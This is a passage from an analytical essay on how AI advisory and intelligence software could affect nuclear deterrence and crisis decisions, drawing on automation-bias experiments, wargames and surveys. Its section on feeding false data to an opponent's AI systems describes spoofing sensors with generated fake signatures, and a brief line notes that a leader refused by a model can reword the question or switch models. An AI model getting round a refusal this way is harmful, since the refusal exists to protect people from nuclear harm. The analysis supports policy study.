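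Software could also make losses easier to feel by showing each option next to the choice not to strike, or by showing what one destroyed district would look like. Nobody has tested which kind of display makes a leader more careful.

### The moral buffer

A leader may also hold back because the deaths would be their own doing. Let G be the burden of having ordered them, which the leader bears whether or not the opponent fights. Acting is then worth (1 − p)B − pC − G, and the threshold becomes

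(B − G − S)/(B + C)

With B = 10, C = 40, S = 0 and G = 4, the threshold is 6/50, or 0.12, compared with 0.20 when G is zero. A leader who believes p = 0.15 holds back only if they feel that responsibility.

The engineer Cummings (2006) argues in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that a computer interface can reduce this burden by acting as a "moral buffer" between people and the harm they do. The screen keeps the victims out of sight, and the user may also come to feel that the computer made the decision. Her example is APACHE, a hospital system that estimates when further treatment would be futile. Its designers meant doctors to consult it as one source of advice, but Cummings worries that after years of accurate predictions, overworked staff could follow it by default and tell themselves that the computer had turned off the life support.

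Experiments support parts of this argument. In Stanley Milgram's studies of the 1960s, an experimenter told participants to give another person electric shocks, which were fake. Cummings reports that 35% refused when the victim was in a remote place, compared with 70% when the victim was in sight. The 70% comes from a version in which participants had to hold the victim's hand on a metal plate; when the victim was only in the same room, about 60% refused. Distance clearly mattered, but the studies tested obedience to a human authority, not to a computer.

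Cummings cites interviews with 29 male computer science students, who held computers at least partly responsible for computer errors. Skitka found a link between making errors and off-loading responsibility to the aid, but this is weak support because the students in that study answered after the flights and could have been making excuses. No experiment has tested the whole chain from advice on a screen, to a weaker sense of responsibility, to a greater readiness to kill. Cummings presents the buffer as a possibility and does not claim to have tested it.

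Physical distance probably matters less for heads of government, who have ordered wars from far away for centuries, than having an AI to blame. They can blame human advisers too, but an adviser can later publicly deny having recommended the attack.

A leader who feels less responsible may still be blamed. *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interaction* (2022) concludes that people using a system far more capable than themselves may be right to feel they contribute little, but outside observers still hold them responsible when things go wrong. If observers trust the system, a leader might expect harsher criticism for wrongly overruling it than for wrongly following it. Fear of blame would then strengthen automation bias.

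### Having to answer for a decision

In a 2000 experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether accountability reduces automation bias. Students flew simulated flights with an automated aid. Those who knew they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer events, followed fewer wrong instructions and did better at the task as a whole, according to Cummings, who reports the direction of these effects but not their size.

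In a later experiment, reported in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, Shah and Bliss (2017) gave 52 undergraduates a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but in this small sample, making students answer for their choices eliminated that difference.

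Professional pilots responded differently in the simulated flights that Mosier, Skitka and colleagues describe in *Automation Bias*. Telling pilots that they would be accountable had no significant effect, but those who said they felt accountable for their performance checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. The researchers found this link only after the experiment, and a careful pilot might both feel accountable and check more, without one causing the other. Pilots already answer for their passengers' lives, so a conversation with a researcher may have added little to their sense of responsibility, and the same could be true of a president.

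The effect of accountability probably also depends on what people are held accountable for. Judging staff by how many targets they produce, as Israeli superiors reportedly did with Lavender, rewards them for accepting the machine's suggestions instead of checking them.

A US president has sole authority to order a nuclear launch, so nobody else has to approve it. An essay in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs quotes Donald Trump on what could stop him: "My own morality. My own mind." The essay calls the remark blunt but typical of nuclear decision-making. Voters, courts and Congress may judge a president afterwards, but none of them can demand reasons during the fifteen minutes in which the president might have to decide.

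The timing matters because accountability works best when people know before deciding that they will have to explain themselves, according to a 1999 review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock cited in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019). The review also found that accountability helps most when people don't know what their audience thinks. Leaders usually know what their party and voters want to hear, so they can prepare a justification instead of examining the advice.

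Wilkins points out that earlier experiments had an authority figure in the room, which makes them a poor guide to how someone with no superior would behave. He had 40 people play a computer game with no such figure present. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half believed that nobody was collecting data. The two groups shared different amounts of resources with their automated partner and ended with different scores, but did not differ significantly in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. People who think their data will be thrown away may try less hard. Wilkins calls his results inconclusive, and they do not show that a leader with no superior would respond to accountability.

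A prime minister who has to persuade a cabinet before going to war faces conditions closer to those in the 2000 experiment. Ministers, some of whom may want the prime minister's job, can ask for reasons while the decision is still open.

### Advisers, dissent and AI red teams

The people around a leader can demand reasons even when the law doesn't require the leader to give any. In *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'*, Slovic and McDermott (2026) look to such people as a check on a president whose psychology, in their view, makes unwise nuclear use more likely. An official can ask a question, stall or resign. An AI model can also refuse a request, as some did when Touchent asked directly about nuclear use, but a leader can reword the question or switch to another model.

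An example with invented numbers shows what happens if software replaces advisers. Suppose a forecast contains a serious flaw and each adviser independently has a 30% chance of noticing it. Candid advisers who notice the flaw always speak up, but frightened ones do so only one time in five.

| People around the leader | Chance the leader hears about the flaw |
| --- | --- |
| Five candid advisers | 83% |
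| Two candid advisers, after software has replaced three | 51% |
| Five frightened advisers | 27% |
| Five frightened advisers and an independent AI critic | 49% |

The AI critic in the last row notices flaws as often as one adviser does and always reports them. It helps the frightened group a lot, but that group still does worse than five candid advisers. If the critic ran on the same model that produced the forecast, it might have the same blind spot and add almost nothing.

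Advisers who keep their jobs may also lose the skill to notice flaws. Cummings cites research showing that too much automation erodes operators' skills and their awareness of what is going on, and something similar could happen to political advisers. Young analysts learn to judge a rival state by writing assessments that senior colleagues then criticise harshly. If software writes the first drafts, a ministry could save money immediately but have no experienced sceptics ten years later. Nobody has measured this among political advisers, but Petrov doubted the satellites partly because he knew their software so well, and a government could lose that kind of expertise.

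In a 2024 study for the Carnegie Endowment, Christopher Chivvis and Jennifer Kavanagh propose using AI as a red team, which attacks a plan and the assumptions behind it. This could strengthen the group around a leader, because advisers often share a background and a view of the enemy, and a junior official may not want to be the only one objecting. An AI system has no career to protect and can produce an objection before the meeting starts.

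Existing experiments give limited support to the idea of an AI red team. In Batista and Griffiths' number game, a chatbot that tried to contradict people's guesses did better than an ordinary one. But choosing examples without regard to the guess worked about twice as well as contradicting it, so automatic opposition is a poor substitute for independent evidence. When Lamparth's team asked language models to simulate arguments, the results were also far too harmonious. An AI red team would have to overcome models' tendency to agree with their users, and it would help only if the leader read what it wrote.

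A human's objection can also carry more weight because the person has something to lose. When a defence minister threatens to resign over a plan, the leader learns how strongly the minister believes it is wrong. An AI model can produce the same objection, along with ten others, without risking anything, and the leader can easily dismiss them.

### Leaders whose subordinates are afraid

Some leaders already hear little honest disagreement. McDermott (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, notes that many leaders of new nuclear powers run personalist regimes, where institutions and public opinion constrain them less than in a democracy. This leaves more room for their own biases, including overconfidence and the illusion of validity, which is trusting a judgement because it makes a coherent story. A fluent AI briefing could easily provide such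 a story.

On 21 February 2022, three days before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Vladimir Putin held a televised meeting of his security council. When Sergei Naryshkin, the head of foreign intelligence, hesitated over his answer, Putin told him to speak plainly, and Naryshkin stumbled until he gave the expected answer. Any colleagues who doubted that victory would be quick had just seen how Putin treated hesitation. A leader whose advisers are afraid to object has more to gain from an AI system that gives candid assessments than a leader who already hears objections every day.

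Although an AI system does not fear the leader, frightened officials may still supply its data, write its instructions and decide which of its answers the leader sees. The Soviet watch for a nuclear attack in the 1980s shows how this can go wrong. The KGB defector Oleg Gordievsky said that his colleagues in London reported alarming signs they did not believe, because Moscow had asked for such signs. Better analysis in Moscow could have corrected this only if it exposed the reports as worthless. A leader who trusted the computer because it had no motive to flatter would still be relying on those officers' reports.

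China's military has shown interest in AI as a remedy for weaknesses among its officers. Elsa Kania reported in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) that the military hoped AI would support commanders' decisions. Chinese military publications have long complained about incompetence, using the phrase "five incapables" for officers who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. Xi Jinping has also purged many senior officers, which suggests that doubts about loyalty could be a second motive for relying on software, but this evidence does not establish a plan to replace distrusted officers.

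Staff in a democracy are freer to disagree with the leader, but this helps only if the leader listens to them. A president with hundreds of experts can still prefer a private conversation with a chatbot, as Trump reportedly did before the raid on Venezuela. The experts then can't object to the chatbot's advice because they don't know what it was.

### When calmer advice restrains

Fear and anger also start wars, so advice that calms a leader could strengthen deterrence. The Georgetown essay argues that leaders who stayed calm in a crisis have been the ultimate constraint on nuclear use, and warns that fear or anger can strongly influence decisions about it. In 1962, days of argument led Kennedy to switch from an air strike to a blockade of Cuba.

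Anger can raise B because punishing the enemy becomes part of what the leader stands to gain, so the threat must be more credible to deter. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* found that the effects increasing support for nuclear strikes were particularly strong among people with punitive attitudes. A sober adviser who asked what the punishment would achieve might lower B again.

Dread of war raises C and makes a threat more likely to succeed, but fear of a surprise attack raises q and can make the leader strike first. A calm briefing that lowered q from 0.70 to 0.50 would bring a panicked leader back below the preemption threshold of 0.60.

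Figures that only dull the leader's feelings do not have this benefit. If every loss felt half as bad, F would fall from 60 to 30 and L from 100 to 50, so the threshold would not change. Deterrence would still suffer, because C would shrink while B felt as large as before. Calm advice therefore helps when it corrects an exaggerated fear of being attacked or makes revenge less satisfying. For example, a briefing could correct that fear by explaining why the neighbour's naval alert looks defensive. A table that records a burning port as a 60% loss of handling capacity would not correct the fear or make revenge less satisfying, and it might make the war easier to order.

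## How an opponent's threats reach a leader advised by AI

A briefing can describe the neighbour's naval alert as defensive only if the people and software that wrote the briefing received some sign that it was. The neighbour wants that sign to reach them because, to keep the leader's fleet in port, it has to raise p, the leader's estimate of the chance that the neighbour will fight, above 0.20 while keeping q, the leader's fear of being attacked, below 0.60. The neighbour can choose its words and actions, but it has little control over how the leader's government processes them.

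Suppose the neighbour moves six bombers to an airfield within range of the island. Ground crews park them in the open so that satellites can see the bombers and see that no weapons are nearby. The neighbour then sends a private message through a third country's ambassador, warning of unspecified grave consequences if the fleet lands and offering to send the bombers home once the fleet stands down. The bombers make the threat credible, while the absence of weapons and the offer provide the assurance. The vague wording leaves both governments room to back down without humiliation.

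### From the airfield to the briefing

When an opponent threatens a leader with bombers and also sends a message containing an offer, the two signals reach different parts of the leader's government. Satellite images of the bombers go straight into the defence ministry's software. The message goes to a diplomat, who may keep it out of any shared system because it is secret. The software's data then includes the threat but not the offer, and this is more likely the more sensitive the offer is.

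Next, software sorts the images into categories, and a broad category can hide most of the signal. Suppose the leader starts with p = 0.15. A neighbour that means to fight would move bombers to this airfield 80% of the time, and one that is bluffing only 40% of the time, because the move leaves another border exposed. A leader who learns exactly what happened should double the odds, which raises p to about 0.26 and keeps the fleet in port. But suppose the software records only "increased air activity". That label is accurate, but 95% of determined neighbours and 90% of bluffers would show it, so p rises to just 0.16 and the fleet sails.

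Threats made through gestures, such as parking armed bombers in the open, are especially easy for an AI system to miss. A program that counts aircraft will report six bombers whether or not they are armed, unless its designers also made it detect weapons. Human analysts miss gestures too, but they can ask why anyone would leave valuable aircraft in the open.

Finally, a language model may condense dozens of reports into half a page, and the offer to withdraw the bombers is a subordinate clause in one of them. If collection, classification and summary each preserve the offer 80% of the time, it reaches the leader about half the time.

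A summary can also make explicit a threat that the sender left vague. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) measured how much the wording matters. They asked 800 British adults to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against its forces. When the warning did not mention a nuclear weapon, 35% of respondents thought Russia would probably use one if NATO ignored it. When Russia explicitly threatened to use one, 56% thought so. Support for using missiles or strike aircraft anyway fell from 54% to 45%.

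Some of that difference may have other causes, because everyone read the vague version first and the explicit version added that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order. Still, a model that reported a threat of "grave consequences" as a nuclear threat could raise p considerably. It would also remove the room for retreat the neighbour had deliberately left.

Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, expects time pressure to make such losses worse. Governments already find it hard to show resolve and restraint at the same time, and he argues that subtle signals would be lost in crises that move at machine speed, even if good information about an opponent's intentions were available. He acknowledges that his argument is mostly deductive, since there are few nuclear crises to study.

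### Signs of restraint

Software can also keep information that staff who are hostile to the opponent would discard. Johnson quotes the political scientist Robert Jervis, who observed that a decision-maker who thinks the other side is probably hostile will see ambiguous information as confirming that view. After years of quarrelling over the island, the leader's officers may assume that unarmed bombers are waiting for their weapons.

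Restraint mostly consists of things a state doesn't do, and people rarely report those. A monitoring system can check every day whether the neighbour has emptied its munitions depots, cancelled leave or moved medical supplies. Suppose the bombers' arrival has raised q, the probability that the neighbour is preparing to attack, to 0.65, enough for the leader to strike first. A neighbour preparing to attack would have quiet depots one time in four, while one that was only signalling would have them nine times in ten. Seeing quiet depots therefore lowers q to about 0.34, and the leader waits.

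This advantage depends on who built the system. If the same hostile officers labelled its training examples, it may reproduce their suspicions more consistently than the officers themselves did. The system also needs a long record of normal activity at the depots before it can report that nothing has changed.

### Not knowing how the other side uses AI

The neighbour cannot see which categories the leader's software uses or what the software leaves out of a summary. It could test its message on a commercial language model, but it would not know what instructions, data or even language the leader's system uses. Touchent found that some models gave very different advice about the same crisis in English and Japanese, so a successful test might reveal little about how the leader's system would handle the message.

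The leader has a similar problem, because an AI system may have suggested the neighbour's move. Bombers at the airfield are evidence of resolve only if a determined neighbour is more likely to send them than a bluffer is. If planning software recommends the move in every crisis and governments usually accept, bluffers will make it as often as determined neighbours. In the earlier example, the chance that a bluffer sends the bombers rises from 40% to 80%, and p stays at 0.15. A signal remains evidence of resolve only if it has drawbacks serious enough that a bluffer would reject the advice to send it.

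A leader could also read too much into the move. Johnson notes that leaders tend to see adversaries as more centralised, disciplined and in control than they are. An awkward phrase that the neighbour's software drafted and a tired official approved could look like a deliberate threat.

A wargame by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, described in *Algorithmic Stability*, tested half of this double uncertainty. CSIS recruited 29 players with at least ten years of national security experience and ran two exercises in early 2023. The players advised Green State, a nuclear power whose ally, Orange State, had a maritime dispute with a nuclear-armed rival, Purple State. The researchers randomly assigned players to two groups. One received an intelligence estimate of Purple's AI capabilities, which were roughly equal to Green's. The other knew that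 Purple had AI but not how good it was or how Purple used it. The briefings were otherwise identical.

The game had three rounds. The first was a crisis in which each player chose three responses from a list of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options, which CSIS ranked from 1 (mildest) to 6. In the second, Purple struck an airfield and a naval base in Orange State, killing four of Green's military advisers. In the third, Purple attacked both countries with conventional weapons, hitting Green's early-warning radars, and threatened to use nuclear ones. The researchers had fixed Purple's moves in advance, so the players could not deter it.

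| | Purple's AI known | Purple's AI unknown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mildest signals chosen in the first round (level 1) | 10 | 4 |
| Mid-level probing in the first round (level 3) | 14 choices (36%) | 23 choices (60%) |
| Preferred part of Purple's military network to attack | Systems that process data and support decisions | Weapons |
| Response to the widespread attack | Limited strikes | Stronger conventional strikes |

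Players who knew about Purple's AI expected it to pick up weak signals, so they felt able to send them while they looked for a way out of the crisis. Players who didn't know about it used stronger moves to find out what Purple could do and how determined it was. This is worrying because a probe meant to gather information can look like preparation for attack.

Only the difference in the final round was statistically significant. The two groups did not differ significantly in the overall severity of their first responses, their choice of targets or their ratings of the risk of nuclear escalation. The first-round contrasts, which CSIS selected from six levels of response, are therefore only suggestive. The percentages imply about 77 choices, but 29 players choosing three each would have made 87, and CSIS does not explain the gap. Players also discussed the crisis with others in their group,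 so one persuasive person could have influenced several answers.

The players' reasoning may be more useful than the counts. Both groups wanted more surveillance aircraft near Purple, and both worried that Purple's warning software might not distinguish a show of resolve from deliberate escalation. Some players in the first group thought such confusion was unlikely. They reasoned that wars are rare and surveillance flights are common, so software that learned from past data should treat extra flights as routine.

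The argument is reassuring about q but worrying about p, because software that classifies most military movements as routine may do the same with one meant as a final warning.

These players resembled a leader's advisers much more than students do. But they used no AI themselves, and Purple had no real software that could misread their signals. The game shows how experienced people send signals to a rival they believe has AI, but not how such a rival would receive them. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of not knowing a rival's AI capability from the effect of the possibility that it is superior. CSIS suggests further games with rivals whose AI is better or absent.

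### Feeding false data to an opponent's system

All of this assumes that the neighbour wants the leader's software to work, but the neighbour may prefer to fool it. Opinio Juris' *Symposium on International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2026) describes how generative AI can produce fake radar, acoustic and thermal signatures, as well as forged speech and text. Some of these fakes are meant for other machines, so no human needs to see them.

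Geist and Blumenthal (2019), in *Military Deception*, explain one way to make deceptive data. A program called a generator produces fake examples while a second program, the discriminator, tries to identify them, and each improves using the other's results. The method became known for realistic pictures of imaginary people, but it could imitate the sensor readings of a missile launcher. A military could also mix fake traces into its own radio traffic, so that its opponent would lack the clean examples of real traffic that most methods of detecting fakes require.

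False data can undo the benefit of watching for restraint. If the neighbour learns that the leader's system monitors its munitions depots, it can move bombs at night in ordinary lorries. Suppose a neighbour preparing to attack can make its depots look quiet eight times in ten. Quiet depots then lower q only from 0.65 to about 0.62, which is still high enough for the leader to strike first. An honest neighbour also suffers, because the leader can no longer tell its restraint from a trick.

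A state trying to deter an attack has to be careful about deception. Decoy ships might persuade the leader that an invasion would fail. But if the leader's analysts discover the decoys, they may also discount the real ships. Geist and Blumenthal warn that a deception the enemy sees through is worse than useless.

The CSIS players faced a similar conflict. Those who knew about Purple's AI discussed spoofing the applications that helped its senior leaders analyse the crisis, hoping to slow Purple down. But they were also trying to send those leaders a message, and in the final round they discussed signalling to both the humans and their algorithms. Some players in the other group said that attacking Purple's communications was dangerous because bad algorithms would get worse without new information. Software working from old data would not take a ceasefire offer into account, so the offer could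 not restrain a leader who relied on that software.

### Geist's case for a thicker fog

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, sees a benefit in this confusion. In *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), he argues that AI will help a state hide its missile launchers and submarines at least as much as it helps an opponent find them. Many analysts fear that AI will let one state find all of another's launchers and submarines, and so tempt it to destroy them in a surprise attack. Geist calls systems for automated deception "fog-of-war machines". If they work, a would-be attacker can never be sure of having found every launcher and submarine, and Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* presents this as a way for nuclear deterrence to hold.

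The attacker's chance of finding every target falls quickly as the number of targets grows. If the attacker has a 95% chance of finding each of 20 launchers, and the chances are independent, it finds all of them about 36% of the time. If decoys reduce each chance to 80%, it finds them all about 1% of the time. A leader who expects even one surviving launcher to destroy a city has a strong reason to hold back.

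More sensors would not necessarily solve this. Geist gives two reasons, according to Lin's (2025) review of *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*. The first is that data may be false, and deciding which data to ignore requires a theory that the data cannot supply. The second is computational complexity, which is how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. If a satellite photographs ten identical lorries twice, an hour apart, there are about 3.6 million ways to match the lorries in the two pictures. With a third picture, there are about 13 trillion ways to match them across all three.

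Computers can use shortcuts instead of checking every combination, and Lin points out that real battlefields may be much easier to analyse than the worst case in theory. An approximate answer may also be good enough. But shortcuts rest on assumptions, such as that lorries stay on roads, and the hiding side can exploit an assumption once it guesses it. That side also knows its own forces and can test its tricks on them first. Lin finds it absurd to imagine that a state would do nothing as its missiles became vulnerable.

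Recent events support the claim that deception still works. In *Wars of Deception are Becoming the Norm. America Isn't Ready*, Singer (2025) cites Operation Spiderweb, in which Ukraine hid small drones in tractor-trailers and blew up a dozen of Russia's most valuable aircraft. Here the attackers used deception, which counts against the hope that the fog of war will discourage attacks. Geist and Blumenthal expect better deception to help attackers in some circumstances and defenders in others.

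Whether unclear information makes leaders cautious depends on whether they know it is unclear. Insight Turkey's *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, another review of the book, describes Geist's idea of "engineered multistability", which means deliberately creating situations that have several reasonable interpretations. A leader who sees three plausible maps of the neighbour's missiles may well wait, but if the software has taken in false data and produced a single map marked with 94% confidence, the leader has no such reason to wait.

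Uncertainty about where the neighbour's missiles are makes a successful first strike less likely, but not knowing whether the neighbour is preparing to attack can raise q and make a first strike more tempting. Decoys and false signals are likely to create both kinds of uncertainty, because forces that are hard to find are also hard to watch. Geist and Blumenthal wrote in 2019 that a world dominated by deception would be "more jittery", and that even sincere efforts to build trust would suffer because each side would suspect a trick.

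Geist's argument seems strongest against a planned surprise attack, where a leader can choose to do nothing and lose little. It is weaker in a crisis, when a frightened leader may think waiting is riskier than acting. His book rests on theory, history and hypothetical cases, so it does not measure how much the fog of war restrains a leader, or when it begins to frighten one.

### Automated nuclear threats

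A state that doubts its threats are getting through could send a much cruder signal by announcing that a computer will carry them out. The economist Thomas Schelling explained why giving up control might help. In his example, two climbers are roped together, and one threatens to jump unless the other gives in. The threat is hard to believe because both would die. But if the first climber moves closer to the edge, where either might slip, the second has a reason to give in even without believing that the first would jump. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". An automated system gives up even more control, because a computer will not stop at the last moment unless someone has programmed it to.

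*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) tested whether people find threats more convincing when the side making them uses automation. Nobody on the receiving side got advice from AI, so the results cannot show whether AI advisers make leaders easier or harder to deter.

The scenario was again a Russian invasion of Estonia, set in 2030. Vladimir Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO was using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version humans controlled the launch, and in the other Russia's AI systems would launch automatically if its early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

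The first survey, of 800 British adults in September 2023, also stated that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. A second, of about 1,060 adults in February 2024, left out that statement to make the contrast less stark. The third used this milder wording with 117 British Members of Parliament in October 2024. Each member of the public read one of the two versions, while the MPs read both in random order. The table shows the effect of automating the threat.

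| | First public survey | Second public survey | MPs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Believed chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | Up 12.3 points | Up | No significant change (about 39% for both) |
| Willingness to back down | Up | No significant change | Up; support for crossing the line fell about 9 points |
| Believed chance of an accidental launch if NATO holds back | Up over 13 points | Up | No significant change (26% and 28%) |

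In the first survey, 20% strongly opposed crossing Putin's line when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9% when it was not. But between 42% and 47% supported crossing it, depending on the version. In a later essay, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz reasonably call the effects they found "meaningful but modest".

Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident could help the threatening side, because the target might back down to avoid one. But their figures cover accidents that would happen even if NATO stayed within the line. A danger that remains after backing down weakens the assurance and so lowers S, the value of holding back.

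In the island example, an automated threat might raise p from 0.15 to 0.27, enough to deter a leader with a threshold of 0.20. If the threat also created a 13% chance of suffering the same loss after holding back, S would fall from 0 to −5.2 and the threshold would rise to about 0.30, so the threat would fail despite being more credible. The British respondents evidently did not reason this way, since those in the first survey became more willing to back down. Perhaps they thought a quick retreat would persuade Russia to switch the system off.

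The MPs are the closest of the three groups to heads of government, but few are nuclear experts, and a real leader would not see two versions of the threat side by side. Puzzlingly, automation made the MPs less willing to cross the line but did not make them think a nuclear attack was more likely.

Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. The MPs may have chosen the safer course because they felt less sure of their estimates, since the technology was new and nobody can bargain with a computer. If so, the result gives a little support to Geist's hope that uncertainty encourages caution. The MPs may also have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to the public when the threat was automated and unprecedented. Johnson similarly argues that leaders lose less reputation by stepping back when the danger is outside either side's control and is less a test of wills. In the deterrence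 condition, a good excuse raises S. The survey results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Using automation to protect an invasion has no close historical precedent, and most leaders would hate to give up that much control. The Soviet Perimeter system was defensive, according to Schwartz and Horowitz, and it left the final decision to a human officer.

A state that did automate its threats would also struggle to prove it. It would be unlikely to share the program's source code, which might reveal weaknesses, and if automated threats work, other states have a reason to pretend they have such a system. The survey respondents didn't face this problem because they read in the scenario that the system was on. A real leader would get an estimate from intelligence officers, who might use software to help compare Russian statements and intercepted messages.

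Even a low estimate could matter. Leaving accidents aside, a leader might put p at 0.15 if humans control the launch and 0.90 if a computer does. A 7% chance that the system is really on would then be enough to raise p above 0.20. A summary that left out the claim as an obvious bluff could therefore reverse the leader's decision, even if a bluff was by far the most likely explanation.

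## Conditions and safeguards that change the effect

A summary that leaves out a threat does the most harm to a leader who trusts the software enough to read nothing else. That trust can change with experience. Horowitz describes three periods in how people judge a new technology. He expects them to overrate it at first, in the hype or automation bias period, and then to underrate it in the trust gap, after failures have lowered their expectations but while engineers keep improving the technology. In the third, the calibrated period, experience has brought expectations into line with performance.

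His clearest example of a trust gap is from the American Civil War, when leading Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to breech-loading and repeating rifles that were already mature. The delay in adopting them probably hurt their army. For the first period, he cites the Patriot shootdowns and the 2009 Air France crash, in which he says the pilots trusted the autopilot over their own judgement. The crash is a poor example, because the autopilot had disconnected about four minutes before the plane hit the sea.

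Horowitz thinks the first period, when militaries overrate their software, is the most dangerous for nuclear stability. A military might then rely on the software for early warning, or take more risks in a crisis because it thinks it can see everything the enemy does. In a trust gap, a military doubts a good system and loses its help with tasks such as recognising a false alarm. A small trust gap could still be useful, because operators who doubt a reliable missile detector keep checking it.

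### Testing the model

The model can explain almost any single event, because staff who follow bad advice can be placed in the first period and staff who ignore good advice in the second. To test it, researchers would have to measure a system's accuracy and its users' trust separately over several years, then see whether trust starts too high, falls too low and settles. Trust that rose steadily with performance would count against the model, as would users who stayed overconfident after years of experience. Horowitz concedes that trust in DVD and MP3 players did rise steadily with performance.

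His survey with Lauren Kahn supports the model less than he suggests. People who knew least about AI seemed averse to it, and those who knew a little seemed to over-rely on it, which is the reverse of the model's order. The survey compared different people at one time, while the model describes how a whole community changes over years, so both could be right, but the survey cannot confirm the model's order.

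Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation* (2010), tracked trust over time, but only for two hours. Their 88 engineering students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. In one group, the aid worked properly at first and trust rose. After a wrong diagnosis, trust fell sharply to slightly below its starting level. In another group, the aid failed at the start, and trust recovered slowly but never reached the first group's level. The rise and fall fit Horowitz's first two periods. But the students rated their trust on a ten-point scale, which cannot be compared directly with the aid's accuracy, so the experiment cannot show whether trust fell too far.

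Calibrating trust also depends on the system staying the same for long enough. Suppose users close a tenth of the gap between their trust and a system's accuracy each month. If the system never changes, about 2% of the gap remains after three years. If accuracy improves by one percentage point a month, the gap settles at ten points for as long as the improvement continues. If a new version with unfamiliar faults restores the original gap every six months, 53% of it remains when the next version arrives.

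Officers who learnt that one version of an AI system exaggerated naval threats may discount a correct warning from the next version. Karina Vold, in Erskine's collection, recommends continually monitoring tools that people think with, because a change in the tool can affect the user's thinking.

Horowitz argues that fast progress could reduce the danger, since better algorithms cause fewer accidents, and that slow progress could also reduce it by keeping unready systems out of service. He sees the greatest risk in between, when enthusiasm leads militaries to deploy algorithms that still have serious safety problems. This is plausible for software built for one task, which his article is about. It is less convincing for general-purpose language models, because a leader cannot tell from a better average score which questions the new version still gets wrong. His account would still describe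 the mistakes of holding such models back or deploying them too early, but the later period of fewer accidents might never arrive.

### Second-strike forces, regimes and accidents

Horowitz predicts that states confident in their second-strike forces will take fewer risks with AI because they have less to gain from it. A government that expects its submarines to survive, for example, gains little from a warning system that is faster but less reliable. He expects more vulnerable nuclear powers, such as North Korea and perhaps Pakistan, to find automation more tempting than the United States. Secure forces also limit the harm from software errors, because a leader with less to lose from being struck first can wait despite a false warning.

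Russia doesn't fit the prediction well. It has missile submarines and mobile launchers, yet its president has described a nuclear-armed underwater drone, and Russian sources have discussed uncrewed nuclear bombers. Horowitz attributes this interest to Russia's weakness in conventional forces, which makes it rely more on nuclear weapons. The explanation is reasonable, but adding a second cause makes the prediction harder to disprove. It would be stronger evidence against the prediction if a state with secure forces fully automated its early warning, or if several states with vulnerable forces refused to.

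Autocratic rulers may also delegate to machines because many of them distrust their own soldiers. Software cannot join a coup or refuse a launch order out of hidden disloyalty. Horowitz expects some autocrats to be wary of delegating to machines at first and then to embrace it, because having fewer people between the ruler and the weapons gives the ruler more central control. The people removed might include those who would have asked whether the ruler had read the opponent's offer. Horowitz thinks Leninist regimes such as China are especially prone to centralise like this. China's agreement with the United States on human control is only weak evidence against this view, since a ruler can keep the launch decision and still replace the advisers.

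How dangerous AI seems also depends on what people believe about accidents. According to normal accident theory, some systems are so complex, and their parts so closely linked, that small failures will combine in ways nobody foresees. People who accept this, and who think luck prevented an accidental nuclear war, should expect AI to add danger. Those who credit training and planning may consider the risk manageable. Horowitz leaves open which view is right.

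In his model, accidents also help end the first period because people stop trusting systems that haven't earned it. That can work for tools that fail often and do little harm when they fail. But missile-warning software could run for years without a visible failure and then fail during a crisis.

### Training with deliberate failures

Trainers can let people see an aid fail before its failures matter. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008) with 24 engineering students, excluding one who didn't follow instructions. The students ran an earlier version of the spacecraft simulation. An automated aid signaled faults, diagnosed them and recommended repairs, and the students could check the readings themselves. The researchers warned everyone that the aid might fail. During training, half of the students also saw it miss two of ten faults.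 In the 100-minute test, the aid missed two faults and later gave one wrong diagnosis.

Reichenbach and her colleagues used a different kind of failure, a wrong diagnosis. Half of their students saw one at the start of the session, and all of them saw one at the end.

| Error in the test | Students who only had a warning | Students who had also met a failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bahner: overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 80% | 18.2% |
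| Bahner: overlooked the second fault that the aid missed | 22.2% | 18.2% |
| Bahner: followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |
| Reichenbach: followed the wrong diagnosis | 20.4% | 4.5% |

Students who saw the aid miss faults learned to keep watching when it was silent, but did not learn to doubt its diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with the opposite pattern, in which students who met wrong diagnoses in training checked later ones more carefully but did not watch more closely when the aid was silent. The students who had only a warning caught up by the second missed fault, presumably because the first had taught them to keep watching, but a government that misses a real attack may not get a second chance.

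Juergen Sauer and colleagues (2016), whose experiment Horowitz cites, trained 45 people for three and a half hours with an aid that was either fully reliable, prone to missing faults, or prone to wrong diagnoses. In a three-hour test a week later, everyone faced both kinds of failure. People who had trained with missed faults showed very high automation bias when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. Wrong diagnoses also caused far more errors than missed faults did. The differences in trust from training disappeared during the test, so such training may need repeating.

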